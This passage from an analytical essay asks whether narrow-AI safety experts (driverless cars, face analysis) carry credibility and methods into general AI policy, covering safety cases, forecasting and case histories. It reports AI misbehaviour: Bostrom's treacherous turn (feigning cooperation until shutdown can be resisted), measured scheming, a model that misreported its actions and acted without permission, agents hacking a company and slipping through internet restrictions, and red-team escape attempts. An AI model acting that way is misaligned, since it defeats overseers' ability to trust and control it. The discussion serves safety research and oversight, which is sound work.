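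3. Governments give the subject to whoever already handles that sector.
4. A different part of government later takes up general AI and looks for advisers among people it knows as AI experts.

Korf provides evidence for the second step. He lists expert systems, computer vision, speech understanding, robotics and machine learning among the fields that began within AI and came to have their own conferences and journals. Many of their researchers no longer thought of themselves as working on AI. His best example is expert systems. He considered them the most widespread practical application of AI, but their builders regarded the work as a separate field. He does not say how many people had left AI or what became of them.

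The third and fourth steps are plausible guesses about governments. Driverless cars would go to a transport ministry, software that reads scans to medical regulators, and recommender systems to officials who deal with advertising or consumer protection. The experts might well gain authority in those sectors without ever hearing from the officials who deal with general AI.

According to the credibility argument, solving a visible problem earns people influence. If all four steps happen, solving it also starts the process that takes that influence away. This would hurt the government too, because on McCorduck's account the people left under the AI label are those working on what doesn't yet work. A ministry that consulted only them would miss many of the people with experience of making a system safe in daily use.

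However, the second step is partly a choice. The researchers Korf describes distanced themselves from a label they considered embarrassing. An expert who wants to advise on general AI can instead keep the label, by continuing to publish at AI conferences and to tell officials what her work has in common with other systems. In 1997 she might have lost some respect among computer scientists by doing this, but she loses much less when the label is popular.

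### The label comes back

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, companies have had strong reason to call their products AI. In his 2025 Communications of the ACM column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the historian Thomas Haigh points out that this is unusual, because the computer industry normally invents new names to make old ideas seem exciting, but here it attached an old name to new technology. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge wrote in a 2021 book that many machine-learning experts would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to hear their work called AI. Haigh thinks this was already out of date when the book came out.

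Haigh's explanation is that films and novels have made "artificial intelligence" familiar, while "machine learning" sounds technical. He offers this as a conviction and doesn't test it. Drawing on an essay by Stephanie Dick, Artzi (2025) instead emphasises in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* that machine-learning researchers did not willingly adopt the AI label, which reached them from outside through funding programmes and public communication. If that is right, experts' own preferences have only a limited effect on what other people call them.

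Companies now have a large financial incentive to call their products AI, even the dull but useful ones, whereas in the early 1990s the label might have driven away an investor. Bender cites estimates that worldwide investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024 and that AI companies received 64% of the money going to American start-ups in the first half of 2025. She argues that grouping unrelated products under one name lets sellers benefit from the impression that chatbots make on people.

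Even the 1990s were less uniform than the sayings suggest. In September 1997, four months after Deep Blue's victory, MIT held a briefing for senior managers where speakers from Microsoft, Netscape, General Electric and Disney discussed products that used AI. *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, the summary by Winston, the chairman, opens with the message "AI is back". MIT's AI laboratory co-sponsored the briefing and had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the big companies were evidently willing to have their products associated with the term "AI".

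The game of Go is a more direct counterexample. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, few people stopped considering Go an AI problem. The Computer History Museum cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who argues that the match led China to invest billions of dollars in AI research. That probably credits too much to one match, but success at a narrow task does seem to have drawn attention to the whole field.

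These cases suggest that people call their work "AI" when the term brings them money or respect and avoid it when it does the opposite. Computer algebra is the main exception, since progress on the problem apparently did cause the reclassification. If AI's reputation matters more than success on the problem, then whether a driverless-car expert is called an AI expert in ten years will depend largely on how the public feels about AI then, which she can't control. A collapse in AI investment could make the term embarrassing again.

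### The five applications in 2026

Bender's list of what people call AI includes two of the five applications: recommendation systems and software that matches photographs of the same person. She discusses algorithmic military targeting as a case of AI being used to obscure who is responsible for a decision, so the term still covers automated weapons too.

Driverless cars are also still called AI. Haigh includes them in a slightly earlier wave of "AI-branded technology", and the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls them AI even though it excludes them from its scope.

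There is less evidence about medical scans. Bender counts image processing among the standard tasks of AI research and mentions technicians who operate largely automated medical equipment, but she doesn't discuss software that reads scans. It would be odd if that software were no longer called AI when photograph matching still is, though this is only an argument by analogy.

Bender's account is useful because she would prefer people not to use the word this way. But much of this evidence comes from her one article, and it shows how writers and sellers talk, not how a minister's office decides whom to invite. An official who hears "AI" may think of something specific. Haigh reports that when someone at his university mentions artificial intelligence, they almost certainly mean generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. He also says that protein folding has faded from public attention,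 even though it brought DeepMind researchers a Nobel Prize in 2024.

This danger differs from the one in the sayings. An expert on driverless cars may keep the AI label and still lose her audience because another kind of AI has become the typical example. That could happen whether or not anyone solves driverless cars, so avoiding solved problems would not protect her. The label is also less useful to her because it is broad. If protein chemists, advertising engineers and chatbot designers can all claim to be AI experts, the title does little to help an official choose between them.

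### Three claims in the counter-argument

The counter-argument combines three claims: that a solved problem loses the AI label, that its experts then lose their standing, and that their work had little to do with AGI. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false.

Moses became provost even though computer algebra had stopped being considered part of AI, so losing the label did not stop him from gaining standing. Korf describes a period when other computer scientists were sceptical of researchers who still called themselves AI researchers, so keeping the label could also damage a reputation.

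The third claim concerns the content of the work, which doesn't change when people rename it. Enthusiasts once hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly had done for genetics, by providing a simple case from which researchers could learn general principles. Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* includes one such comparison, a prediction that computer chess will lead to a new kind of engineering, as breeding flies led to genetic engineering. Haigh concludes that programmers eventually mastered chess with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks. That may understate the usefulness of alpha-beta pruning, which works in many two-player games, but chess programs didn't turn into general-purpose assistants. People still call them AI, and the label hasn't made them more informative about general systems.

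Expert systems may be an example of the reverse. By 1997 their builders no longer considered them part of AI, and Artzi notes that people now treat them mainly as a lesson in empty hype. But earlier researchers had treated logic as central to machine intelligence, and the designers of expert systems gave that place to knowledge. Artzi finds this "almost prophetic" now that language models depend so heavily on what they absorb from text, though he doesn't show that anyone building language models learned from expert systems. The resemblance is still enough to show that a field can stop being called AI and have been right about something general, so whether work on driverless cars is relevant to AGI depends on the methods it uses.

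## Whether safety work on narrow systems carries over to general ones

An engineer who has made driverless cars safer could use three kinds of knowledge to make more general systems safer. She may know techniques, such as how to train a model to cope with unusual inputs. She may know how to show other people that a machine is safe enough to use, which is called assurance. She may also know how long AI takes to get from a good demonstration to a dependable product, which could help her make forecasts. Assurance seems to carry over best, though with large gaps. Techniques carry over when cars and general systems fail in the same way, and forecasts have carried over badly.

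### Techniques and the Casper–Christiano exchange

In December 2022 Casper and Christiano debated techniques for alignment, the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want, on online forums. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano (2022) favoured trying alignment methods on existing language models because this gives researchers real systems to learn from. But he worried that companies would use the methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that frustrated users would turn against alignment as a whole.

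Casper did not dispute that worry, but he objected to the idea that work on existential risk is separate from present-day applications, and he described what success in several of them would require. Driverless cars need models that stay reliable and can detect and handle anomalies. A good recommender system has to infer what people truly want rather than what they seem to want. Limiting the harm from AI weapons would take national and international laws, which would set precedents for other deadly AI. Laws on discriminatory software would define harms and give victims a remedy, and the bureaucracy around these laws might later delay the release of riskier systems.

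Casper found it "incredibly hard to imagine" success in these areas without tools that people could reuse when more was at stake. That is plausible, but he named no tool that people had already reused this way.

He also thought that people worried about existential risk had made needless enemies by dismissing near-term work. He based this on several recent conversations with sympathetic outsiders who had felt dismissed. One reader answered that the people who most need persuading are the engineers building AI, many of whom find near-term campaigners annoying, so an alliance could lose as much goodwill as it gained. Neither had data, and each may be right about a different audience.

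Christiano replied that he agreed with Casper's most important claims and wanted to help people who use AI for contemporary purposes. But he didn't want anyone to judge his own research by its usefulness to them. He was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model reaches its answer by an unusual internal route. A reader might confuse this with the anomaly detection that prevents car crashes. Christiano mainly had two other failures in mind:

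- An AI understands the world in a way very unlike ours, and answers questions by predicting what a human would say instead of reporting what is true.
- An AI knows that people are testing it, and behaves differently once it believes it is free to act.

Engineers can check what was really on the road, so he thought a car was very unlikely to have a serious problem of the first type. He was much less sure whether realistic car failures would involve the internal differences he wanted to detect. Cars also had far more pressing problems, and someone who thought his work was an attempt to fix them would reasonably ask why he wasn't finding out which failures mattered most. A reviewer with that misunderstanding could push the research in a bad direction, and an admirer who shared it would be supporting the work for reasons he considered "kind of dishonest".

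He had similar doubts about Casper's other examples. His research needed an AI to understand only very simple human preferences, not the subtle ones that matter for recommender systems. He also expected rules for catastrophic risk to be extremely different from rules for autonomous weapons, though he said some repurposing might be possible.

Casper answered that any misaligned model has a bug, meaning that some inputs or circumstances will make it do something bad. He struggled to think of a tool that could find the insidious bugs and no others.

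Another participant suggested a truthfulness probe. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Contrastive probing is a way to train one without labelling statements as true or false. It shows the model a statement and its denial, and trains the probe to give each a score between 0 and 1. The two can't both be true, so their scores, p and q, should add up to about 1, and training penalises the probe by (p + q − 1)². Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01, while scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a penalty of 0.49. A further penalty stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5.

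A probe like this might catch a language model that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one. But when a self-driving car drives badly, some part of its learned software isn't good enough to do better. Uber's software failed to identify the pedestrian in Tempe because it lacked the necessary knowledge, which a truthfulness probe can't supply.

Casper thought this example confused the method with its use, because contrastive probing could be used to look for many things besides truth. The other participant partly agreed, saying that research that improves contrastive probing in general could help cars, but research that adds constraints specific to truth probably wouldn't. Casper called this a useful distinction.

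Casper is therefore right about general-purpose tools, and Christiano about how a researcher should spend her time. Someone trying to reduce car crashes would rarely choose to study deception, even if that research later proved useful for cars.

### False reassurance

Experience with narrow systems can also mislead. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines a period in which AI runs vehicles and other machines, and has fewer accidents as it gets smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable AI in a sealed environment, find that it cooperates, and let it out. But an AI with its own goals would have good reason to cooperate only until it was strong enough to stop people from shutting it down. Bostrom calls the change at that point the treacherous turn.

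If he is right, it is dangerous for a car expert to judge such a system the way she judges cars, counting each accident-free mile as evidence of safety. That works for cars because a car doesn't drive well in order to win someone's trust.

The argument may be too strong. If good behaviour is exactly what a deceptive AI would show, then no amount of it can reassure anybody, and even a perfectly safe system would always remain under suspicion. The usual response is to look for evidence that an AI would find hard to fake, such as its internal activity or its behaviour when it can't tell that it is being tested. This is the sort of research Christiano was doing.

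Some of this had become practical by 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports OpenAI's advice that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI also cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, citing press interviews, reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. So a newer model can be less safe than an older one. However, OpenAI found the problem in internal tests, which an AI carrying out Bostrom's treacherous turn would have passed.

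### Adversarial examples as a test case

Casper's side of the argument is stronger for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Christiano himself thought adversarial testing and training could plausibly be useful for both present reliability and future systems.

Researchers first studied the problem closely in image classifiers, where a change too slight for people to notice can alter the answer. To see why, suppose a simplified classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. That may well be enough to change the label from "cat" to "dog".

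Language models have a related weakness, but an attacker can't change a word by 1%. She has to try replacing or adding whole words and see which changes help. She also usually wants a jailbreak, in which the model does something its developer has forbidden, rather than a mislabeled picture.

The general approach carried over despite these differences. Testers attack a model, developers train it to resist, and testers attack again with the new defence in mind. A disappointing limitation also carried over, since blocking known attacks doesn't guarantee safety against new ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that jailbreaks remain possible after training on human preferences, so developers may need further guardrails.

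Other techniques don't obviously derive from work on image classification. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a method called deliberative alignment reduced scheming, or covert misbehaviour, from over 10% to under 1%. The method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. An image classifier can't read rules, so a specialist in classifiers would have had little to contribute beyond general experience in training models. The remaining risk could still be large, since even a rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 cases in a million comparable tasks.

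By November 2026, adversarial testing involved much more than altering the pixels in an image. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to escape OpenAI's security boundaries and reach the internet. An expert on image classifiers would recognise the purpose of these tests, but a background in computer security would be more useful for running them.

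### How engineers build a safety case

Assurance depends less on how a particular model works. Its central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers have since applied it to offshore energy, health care, tall buildings, military aircraft and cars that use machine learning.

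Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. Its engineers might proceed like this:

1. They define the use: one route, in daylight, at no more than 20 km/h.
2. They list hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.
3. They estimate each risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.
4. They remove the hazard if they can, perhaps by getting the council to ban parking on the route.
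5. They reduce what is left. Halving the speed from 40 to 20 km/h, for example, cuts the braking distance by about three-quarters, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.
6. They write down the remaining risk, and a named person decides whether to accept it.
7. They revise the case after every near miss, and whenever the route or software changes, until the shuttle retires.

The finished document starts with a main claim, that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route, and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, such as that the shuttle detects pedestrians in time. Ten thousand successful detections on a test track would be evidence for that smaller claim, but the engineers would still have to argue that the track resembles the route. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed safety case for an AI system because it puts evidence directly under the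 claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect them.

British safety regulation also requires engineers to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means they can stop when a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement it brings. This rule is fairly easy to apply to a shuttle, because the company can compare the cost of another sensor with the number of injuries it would probably prevent.

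### From shuttles to frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general models began to take up safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, identified three obstacles. Nobody had an established way to write safety cases or knew how to show that more dangerous future systems were safe, and neither developers nor regulators were ready to review them. Anthropic published outlines of possible arguments the same year. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but hoped a safety case could put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

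Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think these early efforts borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that the proposals start too late. They mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and rely on tests having found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers test planes, but a plane is safe because people made careful decisions throughout its design, and the lack of a crash in testing would be a poor argument on its own. By the same standard, an AI developer's safety case should start before training, with choices such as whether to keep material on biological weapons out of the data.

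Feakins and colleagues also defend safety cases against critics inside AI safety. One critic, Greenblatt, thought that writing safety cases would harm developers' thinking and wanted them to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case consists largely of evidence about risk that engineers collect as they go. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision somebody has already made.

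This criticism is informed but mostly theoretical. Feakins and colleagues show what an argument about deception and weapons might look like, but not that a company using it would build a safer model. They also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on general models, whose behaviour is too uncertain and complex.

OpenAI moved closer to their position on timing in September 2026, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges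 at each level of capability.

The guidelines cover only training, The Indian Express reports. They recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, checks for tasks that reward cheating, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. An aviation or car-safety engineer would find much of this familiar. Mowshowitz thought the plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried all of it out, but he didn't know whether it would be enough. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety-case process and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release.

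### What does not transfer

The shuttle's engineers made their job easier in step 1 by limiting the vehicle to one route in daylight. Car engineers call such a limit the operational design domain. The definition of a safety case that Anthropic borrowed from the UK's AI Safety Institute likewise refers to "a given application in a given environment". A general-purpose model has no single application, and its users keep finding new uses for it. A company could write a separate case for each use, but it would miss the uses it hadn't thought of.

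A training run is easier to confine than a public release, which may be one reason to start with training. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, so it can at least describe the environment. Still, in September 2026 one of its agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A shuttle doesn't look for ways off its route, so engineers can mostly take the boundary for granted in a vehicle's safety case. For a capable agent, they have to show that the boundary will hold against the agent itself.

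Crash statistics transfer even less well. If a fleet drives M miles without a death, we can be 95% confident, by a standard rule, that the true rate is below about 3/M deaths per mile. After 300 million miles, the limit is one death per 100 million miles. This calculation assumes that future miles will resemble past ones and that the software stays much the same. But AI companies may replace a general model within months, people constantly give it new tasks, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. The catastrophes that worry people most have also never happened, and we can't wait for several of them to measure their rate.

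The severity of those events is also a problem. Feakins and colleagues note that existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity, so even a negligible chance of it outweighs everything else. They suggest that the "reasonably practicable" rule eases the problem, but it is hard to see how, since the rule compares a precaution's cost with its benefit, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Giving extinction a finite value helps more. If one counts only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths. A regulator could weigh that number if someone could justify the probability estimate.

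AI companies also lack the outside institutions that set safety requirements in other industries. Car companies can follow an international standard, ISO 26262, that sets graded levels of required safety, and British law requires offshore energy operators to write safety cases. AI companies have comparable grades, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but the companies set these themselves under voluntary commitments. OpenAI's November account of its reviews mentions an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, but no regulator who could reject a safety case.

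A car-safety expert would therefore still be useful in this area because of her knowledge of hazards, evidence and organisations. This is the strongest part of the credibility argument.

### Driverless cars as a yardstick for AGI

People have also used driverless cars to predict when AGI will arrive. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks reasoned that AGI can't come before driverless cars, because an AI with human-level abilities could certainly drive a car. He relied on a prediction by Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's driving project, that driverless cars would join the roads gradually over the next 30 to 50 years. That put AGI no earlier than about 2049. Brooks concluded that nobody could yet say anything sensible about AGI's promises or threats.

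This inference has two problems. The first is that it is unclear what Urmson meant. A reader pointed Brooks to other interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years, followed by a slow expansion over decades. Brooks answered that those services would be limited, and that Urmson's 30 to 50 years referred to cars that could drive anywhere without help. But in one of the interviews, Urmson seems to be describing how long the cars would take to spread, which depends on factories and investment as well as on AI.

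The other problem is that Brooks's conclusion doesn't follow from Urmson's forecast alone. Urmson was estimating when engineers working only on driving will succeed. If an AGI can drive, machines will be able to drive by that year or the year somebody builds AGI, whichever comes first. Even if the engineers would need until 2049, AGI could arrive in 2035 and solve driving before them. Brooks's conclusion follows only if Urmson had already ruled out an early AGI, and in that case the forecast about cars adds no support for it.

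In 2016, Christiano bet about a dozen times, at even odds, that members of the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016. He lost money, as only the service in Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. Looking back, he thought 30 to 40% would have been a better estimate, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

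He drew a modest lesson from this, that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than benchmarks suggest. He didn't think the gap would be as large for every job. Driving requires a long series of quick decisions with no chance to check them, while a software engineer can write tests and correct mistakes. He also rejected the assumption that driving must be easy for AI because most adults can do it. Evolution has made people very good at perceiving the world and reacting to it, so driving might be as hard for a machine as science or engineering.

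Christiano then gave about a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. His forecast for driverless cars was similar, but he had spent 10 to 20 hours studying them, and people in that industry had told him he was too optimistic. He had spent thousands of hours on transformative AI, and the researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low.

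Hardware may also separate the two, since companies can make a language model much larger without having to fit it into a car. One reader of his post did a rough calculation for a Tesla, whose driving computer uses about 36 watts. Over ten hours of driving, it uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer ten times as powerful, with the same efficiency, would use about 6% of the battery, and one a hundred times as powerful would use most of it.

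By late 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but only within service areas chosen by the operators. They still fell short of what Brooks meant by a car that can go anywhere. By then, general models had become capable enough to hack an outside company. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

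A general model can become dangerous without being able to do everything a person can. This undermines Brooks's practical conclusion, though not his claim that a true AGI could drive. The slow progress of self-driving cars turned out to be a poor guide to how soon governments would have to think about general AI. Christiano's lesson about reliability has held up better. Evidently, GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough for OpenAI to plan a release but too unreliable for the company to go through with it.

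### Narrow products built on general models

All these comparisons treat narrow and general systems as separate, which is less true when companies build single-purpose products on general-purpose models. OpenAI's Codex, for example, is a coding product that runs on a general-purpose model. A fault in the model, such as a tendency to act without permission, can become a fault in the product. OpenAI also hopes to reuse the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, with further training, for later GPT-6 models, so one base model may support many applications.

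The same could happen with cars if a company builds a driving system by adapting a large model trained on text and video. A conventional driving system has no representation of a safety test, but a model trained on text about crash tests and regulators might have one. That alone wouldn't make it drive more carefully under observation, but it would give the company a reason to check whether it does. This would change the Casper–Christiano dispute, because tools for detecting such behaviour would become relevant to cars in a way that Christiano doubted in 2022.

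The safety case would become harder to write. The shuttle's engineers could trace most hazards to their own decisions, but a company that adapts somebody else's model depends on the supplier's choices about data and training, and may not know what those choices were. A case that covers the whole life of the system, as Feakins and colleagues want, would have to include the supplier. Restricting the shuttle to one route would still limit where it can do harm, but it wouldn't remove what the model had learned elsewhere.

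If better general models also improve automated driving, N and G are likely to move together. Forecasts would then also be less independent, and progress in driving would partly measure progress in general AI. However, a car can't wait long for an answer from a large model in a distant data centre, so the limits on what can run in the vehicle would still matter.

Domain experts can avoid much of the carry-over problem by working on narrow products built on general-purpose models. An engineer who checks the safety of a driving system built on such a model has to learn how general-purpose models fail, and can truthfully tell officials that she works on one. How much she learns will depend on whether the supplier lets her examine the model or only the car.

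## Case histories of domain experts and organisations in AI policy

Several people and one youth organisation have moved from work on a narrow AI application towards AI policy in general. Their histories can be compared by what their reputations were based on, what access those reputations brought, whether that access concerned one application or AI as a whole, and whether their advice on AI in general drew on their earlier work.

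### Driverless-car safety

Missy Cummings is the closest match to the driverless-car expert described in the credibility argument. A former US Navy fighter pilot, she earned a doctorate on systems that people and machines operate together and spent 20 years designing and testing unmanned systems. In 2016 she urged a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles. A few weeks later, Joshua Brown died in a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The government still did nothing, she recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In late 2021 she became senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency.

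After her time there she drew five lessons for AI at large:

- Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to find.
- Failures are hard to predict. By May 2022 the agency had 758 complaints about two Tesla models braking hard for no obvious reason.
- A statistical guess is a poor substitute for judgement. A driverless taxi run by the company Cruise stopped halfway through a left turn because it expected an oncoming car to turn too, although that car was going too fast to do so.
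- Models need upkeep. Another Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software assumed the dimensions of an ordinary one.
- Small faults can spread through a whole system. When 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's control centre, they caused a huge traffic jam.

Cummings applied these lessons to language models because, she argued, both kinds of system guess the next step from their training data. Her advice on general AI therefore rested almost entirely on her domain work, with mixed results. Her points about upkeep and system-wide effects hold for nearly any software that many people depend on. But she also wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you, and she complained that "Chicken Littles" who thought machines could outsmart humans had too much influence on policy. The first remark has held up poorly, since three years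 later hundreds of agents built on language models broke into another company's computers.

All the official access she describes concerned vehicle policy. She gave her wider advice in a magazine, which doesn't require a government invitation.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has a similar record. He specialised in the safety of software built into machines, and testified as an expert against Toyota in a 2013 trial over unintended acceleration. He later helped write UL 4600, a standard that asks makers of autonomous vehicles for a safety case. In July 2023 he testified to a House subcommittee considering a law on driverless cars. His 2025 book *Embodied AI Safety* extends the subject to other machines that AI controls in the physical world. This is a smaller change of subject than Cummings made, and his expertise is more likely to apply, since a delivery robot also moves a heavy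 object around people. But this work is less useful to a government worried about software agents, and Koopman's best-known appearances before officials still concern vehicles.

### "Gender Shades" and its two authors

Joy Buolamwini began to study face analysis at MIT after a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, whose skin tones varied widely. The programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

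Buolamwini described these findings to a House committee in 2019. In 2020 IBM gave up its general face recognition business, Amazon suspended sales to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until there was a federal law. The companies made these decisions during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the study alone doesn't explain them. Critics of this research objected that guessing somebody's gender is a different task from identifying them, which is what the police want to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) answered much of that objection in December 2019, when its tests found racial differences in false matches across many identification programs.

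In June 2023 Buolamwini was one of a small group of experts who met President Joe Biden in San Francisco to discuss AI in general. She could mainly bring a method from her work on face analysis, which was to split test results by skin tone and gender. The three programs had looked acceptable until somebody did this, and a tester can do the same with a chatbot. The method is useful for finding discrimination, but it helps little in judging whether a model would resist being shut down.

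Gebru moved into general AI through a second body of work. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. In 2023 she joined other researchers in urging the European Union to cover general-purpose models in its AI Act. Her worry about carelessly collected training data goes back to her work on faces. But by 2023 she had also written directly about language models, so it is hard to say how much of her audience came from *Gender Shades*.

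### Social media and bail algorithms

Tristan Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist, then became known for arguing that social media companies compete for people's attention by exploiting their weaknesses. He testified to the Senate on the subject, and a 2020 Netflix documentary, *The Social Dilemma*, gave him a larger audience than most engineers have. In March 2023 he and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They described recommender systems as humanity's first contact with AI, and the new generative models as the second. Harris attended a meeting with Biden that June, and in September he went to the first closed AI forum that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held for senators.

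Harris gained access to general AI policy within months of changing subject. Part of his advice rests on what he already knew, since companies that raced one another for attention may well race to release models. But his experience with social media was no help in judging the talk's opening claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from a failure to control AI. That figure came from a survey question that fewer than 200 people had answered.

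Of the cases in this section, the organisation Encode moved furthest from its original focus. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. Voters rejected the measure, but the bail industry, which had far more money than Encode, also campaigned against it. Encode later co-sponsored two frontier AI bills in California, where co-sponsoring means helping to write a bill and campaigning for it. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025.

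Little in those bills depends on knowing how a bail algorithm works. Encode brought young members, campaigning experience and contacts in the legislature, and it could hire people with the expertise it lacked. Nathan Calvin, for instance, had worked on SB 1047 for another of the bill's sponsors before he joined Encode. An organisation can recruit somebody who already knows frontier models, whereas an individual expert on bail algorithms would need years to learn the subject.

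Encode's history is also relevant to the debate about strategy in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the field's strongest assets are its expert credibility and a vague public sympathy for regulation. He fears that a popular movement built on jobs, data centres and child safety would end up dropping existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will respond to whichever organised groups turn up, so people worried about extinction need allies with more immediate concerns. Encode started with an immediate concern and went on to sponsor bills about catastrophic risk, the reverse of what Leicht fears, though one small organisation with a determined founder is weak evidence about a mass movement.

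| Case | Reputation built on | Access to general AI policy | Did advice on general AI draw on the earlier work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings | Automation and vehicle safety | Little; she wrote for the public | Almost entirely |
| Koopman | Software safety in vehicles | Little | Yes, for physical machines |
| Buolamwini | Tests of face analysis | Met the president, 2023 | Yes, on testing and bias |
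| Gebru | Face analysis, then language models | Campaigned on the EU's AI Act | Partly, on training data |
| Harris | Criticism of social media | Met the president; Senate forum | On company incentives only |
| Encode | Campaign against bail algorithms | Co-sponsored two state bills | Hardly at all |

The two safety engineers have the least access to general policy, although their technical knowledge is the most relevant. Access went mainly to people who could explain a harm to the public and say who was responsible for it.

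None of the six solved the problem that made them known. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that products failed, Harris said that an industry was harming its users, and Cummings warned about cars that were already on the road. On this record, people who expose a failure get attention sooner than people who fix one. Exposing a failure also avoids the AI effect, because people don't yet see an application that still goes wrong in public as ordinary software.

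Their influence also did not necessarily help people who worry about extinction. Cummings used her wider platform to argue for more oversight, but called it irresponsible to ask for a ban or even a pause. Gebru has criticised the pursuit of AGI itself, but regards attention to extinction as a distraction from the people AI already harms. Casper hoped that near-term work would win allies for existential safety, but it can also produce respected opponents, who are entitled to use their reputations to promote their own views.

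### People who started from general AI

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio owe their standing to deep learning. Many of their early successes were on narrow tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, but the method turned out to be general and now underlies chatbots too. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio testified to the US Senate in July 2023 and leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

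Officials listen to them because they are eminent, but that doesn't mean they are right. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with both of them and has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Hinton's forecasts also rest partly on what other people tell him. He told reporters in September 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, and supported this by saying that many researchers now expected superintelligence within a few years, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

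Paul Christiano, Casper's opponent in the 2022 exchange, shows that a specialist in general systems can go straight into government. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique behind ChatGPT that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2024 he moved to the federal agency founded as the AI Safety Institute, where he led the safety work until 2026. He still advises the agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). In lectures in November 2026 he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he added that any number for it was a subjective opinion.

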